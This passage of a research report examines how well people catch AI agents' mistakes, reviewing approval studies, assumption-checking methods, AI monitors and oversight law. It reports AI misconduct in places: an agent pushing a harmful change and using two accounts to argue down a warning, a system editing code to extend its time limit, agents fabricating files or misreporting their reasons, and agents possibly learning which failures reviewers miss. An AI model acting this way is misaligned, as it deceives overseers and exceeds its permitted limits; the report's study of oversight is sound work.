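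Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but people who no longer approve each step have to interrupt to change anything. The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether anything was wrong.

Knowledge of the task seems to have a clearer effect. An AI model rated each user's expertise at the task in the records of 400,000 sessions, and Anthropic compared sessions involving similar work. Novices achieved what they wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%.

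These figures are weaker evidence about fault detection than they appear. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so catching a mistake could itself raise a user's rating. Sessions could also be judged successful because tests passed, so one that ended with an undiscovered defect might count as a success. The records do suggest that people who understand a task get more out of an agent, with most of the gain between novice and intermediate.

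### Faults that people caught

People sometimes catch serious faults in the field. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project, and the project's maintainer rejected it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A student from outside the project had spotted the problem first, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent used two accounts to dispute his warning, and the student, who didn't know the agent was running them, began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, assessed it with help from an AI model, and confirmed that he had been right.

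The student was a fresh observer, like the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island, and he settled his doubts with a test, as the adaptive doctors did. Without the test, he might have explained the evidence away. He was also under no obligation to look, so an organisation can't count on someone like him. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

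Real users also catch some dangerous actions. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues noticed an agent asking to delete the C drive, which holds the operating system on most Windows computers. Some of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier test were included because an employee had refused them while working in their own session. Anthropic does not report how many dangerous actions employees let through.

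A reviewer who correctly rejects an action may still have to check what the agent does instead. The interviewee with the C drive also turned down several requests from an agent while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it complied with the earlier refusals.

Experienced maintainers also turn down many of the changes that agents propose. In March 2026, Microsoft published ten months of records from the team behind the core of .NET, its software platform. The team merged 535 of the 878 changes that a coding agent proposed. The unmerged 39% happens to match the rate at which Claude Code users reject plans, and is just as hard to interpret. Some of those changes may have been faulty, and others unwanted or still waiting for a decision.

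### Real stakes and known faults

Company records cover people with something to lose, but nobody knows which of the approved actions were mistakes. In Anthropic's trial, the experimenters knew which command was dangerous, but the testers had little reason to care. Interviews can reveal why a developer stopped reading but are a poor guide to how well people review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with a trial in which people approved 86% of the dangerous commands, though the participants were different.

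Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe avoided this trade-off in breast screening by slipping cases with known diagnoses into radiologists' ordinary work. A company could do the same with its own engineers, using approval prompts that run nothing when someone approves them. The company would learn most from commands that look routine but depend on an assumption the engineer could know is false, such as a command to clean up a test database when the live one is connected.

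## Tests of ways to make reviewers notice failed assumptions

A company could put harmless faults into its engineers' approval prompts to learn how many they miss, and this might also make them more careful. People in other fields have tried this and other methods, such as training, set procedures for questioning a plan, extra reviewers, and software that checks assumptions. Most of the trials measured something easier, such as how many risks people list or how closely they agree with an expert, rather than whether they notice a failed assumption. Few counted both the faults people caught and the sound work they wrongly rejected, so a method that seems to work may only have made people more suspicious.

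### Training officers to question their first explanation

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy wanted its officers to make better decisions about aircraft whose intentions are unclear. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a course they built from officers' accounts of real incidents. Like Klein, they think experienced officers mostly recognise what is going on. But the more experienced ones also examined the explanation that came to mind, if they had time and a mistake would have serious consequences.

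The course teaches officers to build a story of what must already have happened, and what should happen next, if an assessment is true. They compare the story with the facts and try to explain whatever doesn't fit. Then they ask how many doubtful assumptions the story now needs, and prepare for the possibility that it is wrong.

In one incident, an aircraft appeared at close range over the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, flew towards a US ship and then began to circle. The ship's tactical action officer thought it might be an attacker with a broken radar. The captain thought it was an American aircraft with a broken radio, trying to fly the triangle that identifies a returning friendly. The triangle was barely recognisable, which the captain put down to the pilot doing "a spectacularly lousy job". Both explanations assumed broken equipment, but clumsy flying was easier to believe than an attacker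 stopping to circle in plain view. The captain had weapons ready in case he was wrong, but his explanation turned out to be correct.

The course also teaches a way to find unstated assumptions. An officer picks a conclusion and imagines learning from an infallible crystal ball that it is false, although all the observations are true. The officer explains how this could be, then imagines learning that the explanation is wrong too and has to think of another. Each explanation identifies something that the original conclusion takes for granted. In Grigorev's case, the exercise would have meant supposing that "destroy" was about to delete more than the duplicates, even though Terraform had created the duplicates. One of the few explanations would have been that the state file now listed something else.

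Cohen and colleagues tested the course at two naval schools. At the first, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At the second, 35 officers had two longer training sessions, with no comparison group. The researchers paused a simulated scenario several times to ask the officers questions. At the first school, trained officers named 1.4 pieces of evidence against a given assessment at each pause, compared with 0.9 for the others. At the second, the number rose from 1.6 before training to 2.6 after. Trained officers at the first school were also about twice as likely to say in advance what would make them open fire (13% compared with 6%).

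The evidence that training made officers judge the aircraft more accurately is less clear. Each school used two scenarios. At the first school, 77% of the trained officers agreed with the retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios in one scenario, compared with 43% of the untrained. At the second school, agreement rose from 60% to 81% in one scenario. Training made no difference in the other scenario at each school.

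These are large effects for so little training, and the officers didn't become less confident in their conclusions. But the researchers asked everyone, trained or not, to list evidence that conflicted with an assessment. Although this made the comparison fair, it means the study measured how well officers find such evidence when asked, and nobody asks the reviewer of an AI agent to look for it.

A smaller test was less encouraging. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, gave 29 Army officers 90 minutes of crystal ball training and compared them with eight who had none. The trained officers made fewer remarks that counted neither for nor against an assessment, but they didn't produce significantly more arguments, or better ones overall. They were slower to abandon an assessment on some problems and less likely to cling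 to it on others. This is the pattern one would hope for, because a course that taught only suspicion would make people abandon assessments more readily on every problem. But with only eight untrained officers and several problems to compare, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Learning what experts notice

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York's fire department, devised ShadowBox training to teach people to notice what experts notice, without an expert present. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as which cue to watch or what information to seek, and write down their reasons. They then compare their rankings and reasons with those of a panel of experts. In Hintze's own test on 29 newly promoted fire officers, those who saw the experts' answers scored 87 on a final scenario, compared with 74 for those who didn't.

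Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested the method on Marines and soldiers who were learning to deal with civilians without antagonising them. Among Marines who saw the experts' answers, the trainees' top choice matched the experts' 46% of the time in the first scenario and 59% in the fourth, after about three hours, a relative improvement of 28%. Marines who worked through the same scenarios without seeing the experts' answers ended at 44%. The soldiers, who took 47 minutes on average, improved from 48% to 58%, a relative improvement of 21%, but had no comparison group. A third of the soldiers and more than a quarter of the Marines who saw the experts' answers got worse.

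Agreeing with experts doesn't show that a trainee can notice a failed assumption. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't fit the trust-building approach the course was meant to teach. That was sensible for this purpose, but it means the score shows how far trainees adopted the approach. Nobody has shown that they did better on the job. A ShadowBox course for people who review AI agents would need a panel known to be good at finding failed assumptions. Such a panel may be hard to assemble, since even the advanced programmers in the silent-defect study missed many defects.

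### Imagining that the plan has failed

Project teams use an exercise much like the crystal ball, called a premortem. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommends it partly because people who know a plan's weaknesses are often reluctant to mention them. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, and then they take turns reading them out. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, no one at a 90-minute kickoff meeting mentioned a coming corporate review, for which the team needed a business case. Someone raised it during the premortem, and the team changed the schedule.

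Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that participants produced about 30% more reasons, but that nobody assessed whether the reasons were good.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among students who judged a university's response to a possible security breach, compared with students who did an unrelated task.

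Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad. Neither experiment compared a flawed plan with a sound one, so we can't tell whether a premortem helps people distinguish between them or makes them doubt both equally. The broader claim that thinking of reasons for failure makes people more realistic is also less well supported than it seems. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly.

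The best evidence that a premortem finds the right problems comes from Gallop and colleagues' study of 101 experienced managers and engineers. The researchers gave them a scenario based on a real project to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target instead of on contact. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams listed more risks that judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, considered both plausible and creative. They also identified more of the serious problems that the people running the original project had missed.

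This comes close to testing whether experienced people can find an assumption that will fail. But the lists presumably also included risks that never materialised, and each of those takes time to check. We would need to know how many there were to say whether the premortem made people better at spotting real risks or just led them to list more risks.

EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. However, nobody ran the same projects without a premortem for comparison. A company could reasonably hold a premortem before letting an agent move its servers, but not before each command the agent runs.

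### Checking assumptions in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies ask about assumptions more directly. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion and question each one. This is close to the first step of tracking an assumption. American agencies began using such techniques much more after their failures over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

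Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found no U.S. intelligence agency that routinely measured how structured techniques affected the quality of analysis. There seems to be no controlled trial of the key assumptions check. Many analysts complained that structured techniques took too long, especially close to a deadline, though supporters replied that the techniques saved editing time later.

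Trials of related techniques had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in the first of two experiments but had little effect in the second. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes left people more confident in the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had dealt with the objections.

The best-studied technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst fills in a grid, rating how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count towards the result. This is supposed to stop people from collecting support for a favourite hypothesis, but it discards a lot of information. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example in which four of five pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and the fifth strongly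 conflicts with it. Another hypothesis has almost no support and one mild conflict, but the technique ranks it as more likely.

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use this technique or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given how common various traits were in each tribe. Those who used the technique were better at judging which traits were informative, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. In an earlier experiment, the technique reduced bias towards confirming evidence only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

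These results show that professionals can follow a careful-looking procedure and get slightly worse answers. If the reviewer of an AI agent has filled in a form listing assumptions, that is therefore poor evidence that the review was good. The results don't show that questioning assumptions is useless. The tribe task supplied all the relevant facts, so it had no hidden assumption to find, and the analysts averaged only about 14 months in the job.

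### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A machine's answer can stop people from thinking of facts that count against it, as the flight planner's route seems to have done. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" methods meant to prevent this. They asked 199 online participants which ingredient to replace in a pictured meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right about three-quarters of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

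All three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and its explanation straight away, though they still followed many. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. In 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues similarly found that wrong advice harmed people's judgments of imaginary defendants more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

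The results with professionals are less promising. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's took no longer than the others and were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have become more willing to reject its advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

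In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a language model. Those who gave their own assessment first averaged 82%, and those who saw the model's first averaged 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians who had only the usual reference tools. In the heart sound study, giving their own judgment first didn't protect doctors when the AI's recommendations became worthless.

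If a reviewer judges a case before seeing the AI's answer, comparing the two answers can reveal a disagreement, but the reviewer still has to work out which answer is wrong. Judging first therefore helps most when the reviewer has information the AI lacks.

Judging first also takes more effort with AI agents, because the reviewer would have to do much of the agent's work. An easier version might be for the reviewer to write down two or three facts that must be true for any plan to succeed before reading the agent's plan. Someone booking dinner for a near-stranger could write "my guest can eat what the restaurant serves" without choosing a restaurant. It would be easy to test whether this helps.

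### Practice with failures and planted errors

Warning people that a machine can be wrong seems to have little effect. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether experiencing its mistakes has more effect. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Everyone learned that the program could make mistakes, but only some encountered any during training.

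The researchers identified the readings a person needed to check to verify each diagnosis. This partly answers Moray's objection that studies of complacency rarely define how much checking is enough. People who had experienced failures in training checked more of these readings, though still fewer than they needed to. But when the program later gave a wrong diagnosis, the training didn't clearly stop people from following it.

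The programmers in the silent-defect study also improved after feedback on their earlier solutions, but a single success may have made them relax again. If so, one training session won't be enough, and people will need to keep encountering failures.

Airports project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar idea on volunteers searching for rare targets. The volunteers did short bursts of practice, in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right. They then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. They had become more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from clutter, so such practice should also lead to more false alarms.

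As a rough estimate, suppose someone reviews 1,000 proposals from an AI, and 10 are faulty. If the miss rates from the luggage experiment applied, the reviewer would miss 30% of the faults, or three. If the company planted another 100 faulty proposals, one proposal in ten would be faulty and the miss rate would fall to 16%, so between one and two of the real faults would get through. The reviewer would have to check 100 extra proposals, and would probably reject some sound ones, to stop one or two more real faults. The extra work is worthwhile if a fault could delete a database, but not if it would only misspell a heading.

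The calculation assumes that reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, and that the two are alike. These conditions are harder to meet when reviewing agents' actions than when screening luggage. If a company plants only obviously dangerous commands, its engineers will probably get better only at noticing those.

### Second reviewers and teams

Another remedy is to have two people review each proposal. The weak reviewer in the earlier example catches 40% of faulty proposals and wrongly rejects 3% of sound ones. If a second reviewer is just as good, either can reject a proposal, and they make their mistakes independently, both will miss a fault 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Together they catch 64% of faults, so they stop 32 of the 50 faulty proposals in 1,000 instead of 20. They also wrongly reject about 56 sound proposals instead of 28. Their combined d′ is about 1.9, compared with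 1.6 for one reviewer, so the pair is better at telling faulty proposals from sound ones than a single reviewer who is simply more suspicious.

In practice, reviewers don't make their mistakes independently. The commands that the automated check missed in Anthropic's trial also seemed unusually hard for people to catch. People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. In 2023, Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half believed that a robot had checked the boards before them. The robot had missed five defects. People working with it found 3.3 of these on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups inspected about the same amount of each board, so the people working with the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they saw.

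Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. In *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, Klein (2006) argues that a team can watch more cues and draw on more kinds of expertise than one person, but can also hide early signs of trouble and confuse its members as they try to make sense of them. He concludes that teams may not detect problems better than individuals do. In Keysor and colleagues' second experiment, students who discussed a premortem in a group became no more doubtful of the plan than students who did one alone.

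Combining judgments that people made separately looks more promising. Mandel and colleagues adjusted the British analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. This made far more difference than the technique the analysts had learned. However, averaging can't reveal a fact that nobody in the group knows. A second reviewer is probably most useful if they have different information and haven't yet heard the first reviewer's opinion, like the fresh observers who corrected nuclear crews' diagnoses.

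### Software that checks assumptions

People find it hard to keep looking for a sign that almost never appears, but software can check for it every second. Alvika Gautam, Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed a method for doing this in robots, called assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list what the robot's decision-making software assumes, such as that the floor is level and the wheels turn as commanded. For each assumption, they write a small program that estimates how well it currently holds. The robot compares these estimates with its records of earlier runs to predict whether it will succeed, and can report a problem before or during the task.

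This method automates RAND's signposts. The researchers showed with navigating robots that it could assess the limits of what a robot can do, but this doesn't show that a supervisor would make better decisions with its reports. Designers also have to think of an assumption before anyone can write a program to check it. The designers of the flight planner could have added a warning for when storms were especially unpredictable, but only if they had realised how much depended on the forecasts.

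An AI agent takes on too many kinds of task for its designers to list every assumption in advance. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses another AI model, a monitor, to review the agent's work. The monitor looks for important decisions that the user should check and points to the evidence for each.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors on three sets of 100 cases. In one set, they had deleted several requirements from a software project's instructions, and the monitor had to find where the code made choices that those requirements would have settled. In another, they had introduced defects that the existing tests didn't catch. The third set came from real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The monitor had only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user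 would object to.

In the real sessions, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of cases, depending on the model. When Sun and colleagues organised the record beforehand by linking requests, actions and results, the range rose to 37–61%. With the unorganised record, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions but only 42% on the longest. Monitors that found the evidence didn't always understand what the decision meant.

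The researchers also added a review of this kind to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, the agent's checks of an online service passed because they reused stored responses instead of contacting the service. In another, the plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Codex mentioned neither problem without the review. With it, Codex reported that the connection to the service was still unverified and asked the user which measure to prioritise. A person reading a finished result would struggle to find such assumptions, but the five tasks were chosen for the purpose, so they can't show how often the review would help.

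The benchmark also did not test whether people make better decisions when they have a monitor's findings. They might, since most programmers who obtained evidence of a silent defect recognised it. But reviewers who saw a list of an agent's assumptions caught no more wrong answers than before, and became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A monitor that misses the crucial evidence in four sessions out of ten could have the same effect, especially if people assume that nothing is wrong when it reports nothing.

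### Which steps of tracking the remedies support

| Remedy | Step it mainly supports | People in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal ball training | Knowing what the decision depends on | Naval and Army officers |
| ShadowBox training | Knowing what to look for | Fire officers, Marines and soldiers |
| Premortem | Knowing what the decision depends on | Students, and experienced managers and engineers |
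| Key assumptions check | Knowing what the decision depends on | No known trial |
| Judging first | Interpreting the evidence | Online participants, doctors and veterinary radiologists |
| Practice with failures | Looking for the sign | Volunteers in a simulation |
| Planted errors | Looking for the sign | Volunteers searching images |
| Second reviewer | Looking for the sign and interpreting it | Volunteers inspecting circuit boards |
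| Monitoring software | Knowing what the decision depends on, and looking for the sign | None, only robots and AI models |

The methods that have shown some benefit for experienced people are mainly crystal ball training and the premortem, which help them think of what a decision depends on. There is much less evidence for methods meant to keep people looking for signs that an assumption has failed. Planted errors, monitoring software and practice with failures most need to be tested with experts, because an expert who already knows what could go wrong may need only a reminder to look.

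A team could also combine these remedies. Before an agent starts, the team could use a premortem to list what the agent's plan depends on, then have software monitor every assumption it can measure, such as which database is connected. The team would then only have to check the remaining assumptions themselves. To test this, researchers would have to give experienced reviewers both sound plans and plans that rest on a false assumption, and count how many of each they reject.

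## The dispute over how far human approval of AI agents can be relied on

Many laws and official guidelines already rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether they should. In this dispute, researchers often don't distinguish between noticing a bad action and noticing a false premise, which is a failed assumption behind an action that looks fine.

Passi and Singh give an example of each. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Anyone who read that edit and knew about the limit could see it was wrong. The other example comes from the fruit fly laboratory, where agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an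 agent that moves data between them without adjusting will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it wouldn't usually apply to an agent that writes code or books restaurants. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the article lists what overseers must be able to do.

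| What the overseer must be able to do | How far it helps with a false premise |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Helps with premises the system always relies on, if the provider knows about them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Gives a general warning, without pointing to any premise |
| Interpret the output correctly | Helps little if the output leaves the premise out |
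| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Helps once the overseer suspects something |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | Helps once the overseer suspects something, if the system is still running |

The makers of the flight planner, for example, could have told every pilot that it treated forecasts as certain. But an agent acting on a false assumption may show nothing unusual, because it is working as designed.

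The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but knowing about the bias seems to protect people only a little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who allows ten seconds per case can cause the bias no matter how good the provider's instructions are. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

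Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards among its reasons for amending the Act. By October 2026 only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared, so providers still have no agreed standard for what effective oversight involves.

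The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is more sceptical about oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about it. The two about the technology are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets others. Seven concern how people and machines work together, for example that the person with the final say has real authority. The last three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to do it.

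Overseers can't always use the authority that the rules give them. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they were overworked, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Explanations can also mislead overseers. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations led to worse choices when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can lead people to accept an output without questioning its underlying assumptions. Nearly all of the EDPS's cases are failures, so they show how oversight can go wrong but not how often it does.

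### Green and the burden of proof

If these assumptions are often false, requiring a human reviewer could do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty of them restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research gives no reason to expect any of these approaches to work. Green also argues that the promise of human review reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed software and blame the staff who operate it.

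Green cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a program to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating, because a program that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless.

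In another case, Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the investigators, and the chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, even if a reviewer rejected 90% of the wrong matches and only 3% of the right ones, about seven in ten of the approved matches would still be wrong, so better review couldn't have made this software safe to rely on.

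Green shows that officials use human review to defend bad software, but not that they would have abandoned the software without that review. Green also mentions a contrary case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on human review. A government agency would have to test whether people can oversee the software, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. It would publish the results, seek democratic approval, and keep monitoring after adoption. Without this evidence, Green argues, everyone should assume the oversight doesn't work.

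This rule seems sensible for AI agents too, provided the tests include failed assumptions. Anthropic's trial with a planted dangerous command is the kind of test Green wants, and human approval did badly in it. But engineers who passed it would have shown only that they notice bad actions. Anyone who wants to replace reviewers with software should have to show that the software passes the same tests. Green doesn't favour simply letting algorithms run without humans.

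### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want to keep human oversight but argue that agents as now designed undermine it. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because reviewers tire of approving requests, lose track of what the agent is doing and, as Bainbridge feared, lose the skills they would need to step in.

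They also argue that training can make plans easier to approve without thinking. Developers often train and evaluate models partly on how users react. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is short and sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, later models will produce more plans like it, even if nobody intends this. An agent might also learn to predict which failures its reviewers are unlikely to detect.

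Such a loop would probably reinforce false premises more than bad actions. A user who approves a destructive command usually finds out and complains, which gives the developer a chance to correct the model. An approval based on a false premise stays in the training data as a success if nobody discovers the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in an agent people use.

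Their slogan also goes further than their evidence. Much of what they cite on lost skill comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who reviewed its work. People can also learn from reviewing. The programmers in the silent-defect study resolved more defects after they learned how their earlier solutions had performed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many changes, including regular breaks, planted errors, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from the jobs of people who gain from an approval. These would mostly keep reviewers alert and willing to object, which should help them notice bad actions. One suggestion addresses false premises directly by having the software show reviewers a question at high-stakes moments, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The crystal ball training gives some reason to hope that people can learn to answer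 such questions well, but if the question appeared too often, reviewers would probably answer it without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that make them think harder, and that measuring how reviewers behave is a form of workplace surveillance.

They also reject the objection that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning agents with human wishes, arguing that nobody has demonstrated alignment this good. Even perfect alignment would not prevent mistakes based on false premises. An agent that served its user's wishes perfectly would still book the seafood restaurant if nobody had told it about the allergy.

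Passi and Singh likewise want agents that serve the overseer. They argue that effective overseers must understand the system, see what it is doing, have control over it and intervene in time. Companies mostly provide for intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But being able to pause an agent is of little use to reviewers who can't tell when they should. Passi and Singh want developers to display the few signs that matter for a given task, and employers to give reviewers the time, training and authority to act on them. This should help reviewers notice false premises if developers choose the right signs, which requires anticipating the premises that might fail.

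### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) tries to define what an overseer needs and sets four conditions. Markus Langer, a co-author, also worked on the signal detection account of oversight.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
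- Self-control: the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

Together, these conditions are close to a truism, since someone who knows about a danger, can prevent it and wants to will usually do so. They are more useful for working out why a particular review failed. The testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's trial had the words on their screens and could have refused. Most of them probably lacked attention, which falls under self-control, or a reason to care, which falls under intentions. Grigorev could have stopped his agent and had every reason to, but he didn't know that the state file now described his real platform. Breaks and incentives might have helped the testers but would probably have done little for him.

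Sterz and colleagues leave open how much a reviewer needs to know, because it depends on the context. This is the hardest question for false premises, since no reviewer can know everything a plan depends on, and even a well-informed one may lack the fact that would show a premise is false.

Several people with different information might cover more of these facts. Gaube and colleagues, another group that includes Langer, distinguish three jobs: correcting single outputs as they appear, watching a system's performance over many cases, and enforcing rules and contracts. Different people can do each job. In a case like the heart sound study, someone who compared the AI's results with later diagnoses across a hospital could have discovered that the AI had stopped working.

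### Moving routine approvals to software

If inattention is the main problem, software could take over the approvals that people handle badly. Anthropic has done this for most commands in Claude Code, while still recommending human review of high-stakes changes. Mitchell and colleagues also support automatic checks for properties that can be checked without judgment, as a supplement to human review. Green would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

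For bad actions, the evidence favours this approach, since Anthropic's check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Sending people fewer requests might also make them better reviewers, because people are less likely to miss a fault when faults are common. For example, if 10 of 1,000 requests are faulty, a check might pass 40 suspicious ones to a person, including 8 of the faulty ones. One in five of the requests that person reviews would then be faulty, instead of one in a hundred, but no person would review the other two faulty requests.

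False premises make it hard to tell which requests are routine, as Grigorev's "destroy" command showed. Software that sorts commands by what the agent expects them to do will make mistakes whenever the agent's premise is false. Sorting them by the worst they could do would be safer, because every "destroy" command would go to a person. People would then have more requests to review, and they would still have to find the false premise themselves.

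Having people review only the plans has a similar limit. It makes good use of what they know about the purpose of the work, but the agent makes many of its assumptions only after they have approved the plan.

### Why an agent's own account isn't enough

A reviewer often sees mainly the agent's own description of its work. Suppose an agent has no information about whether a dinner guest can eat seafood. It will write the same proposal whether or not the guest is allergic. A reviewer who sees only the proposal will therefore reject it equally often in both cases, so the hit rate equals the false alarm rate and d′ is zero.

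Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same result. With A for the agent's account,

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid A)}{P(\text{true} \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{false})}{P(A \mid \text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

where "false" and "true" refer to the premise. If the agent would have given the same account either way, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the account leaves the odds exactly as they were. Reading it more carefully makes no difference. An expert may know that premises of this kind often fail, and that is a good reason to ask, but the answer has to come from somewhere else.

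Sometimes the evidence is in the full trace but missing from the agent's summary. An agent that considers unpacking an old archive unimportant has no reason to mention it. A human reviewer or second AI model that reads only the summary will then miss it too.

Agents' accounts can also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions, or hid failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. Passi and Singh therefore consider an agent's explanation of its own behaviour a poor substitute for an audit. More honest agents would reduce this problem, but they still couldn't report facts they didn't have.

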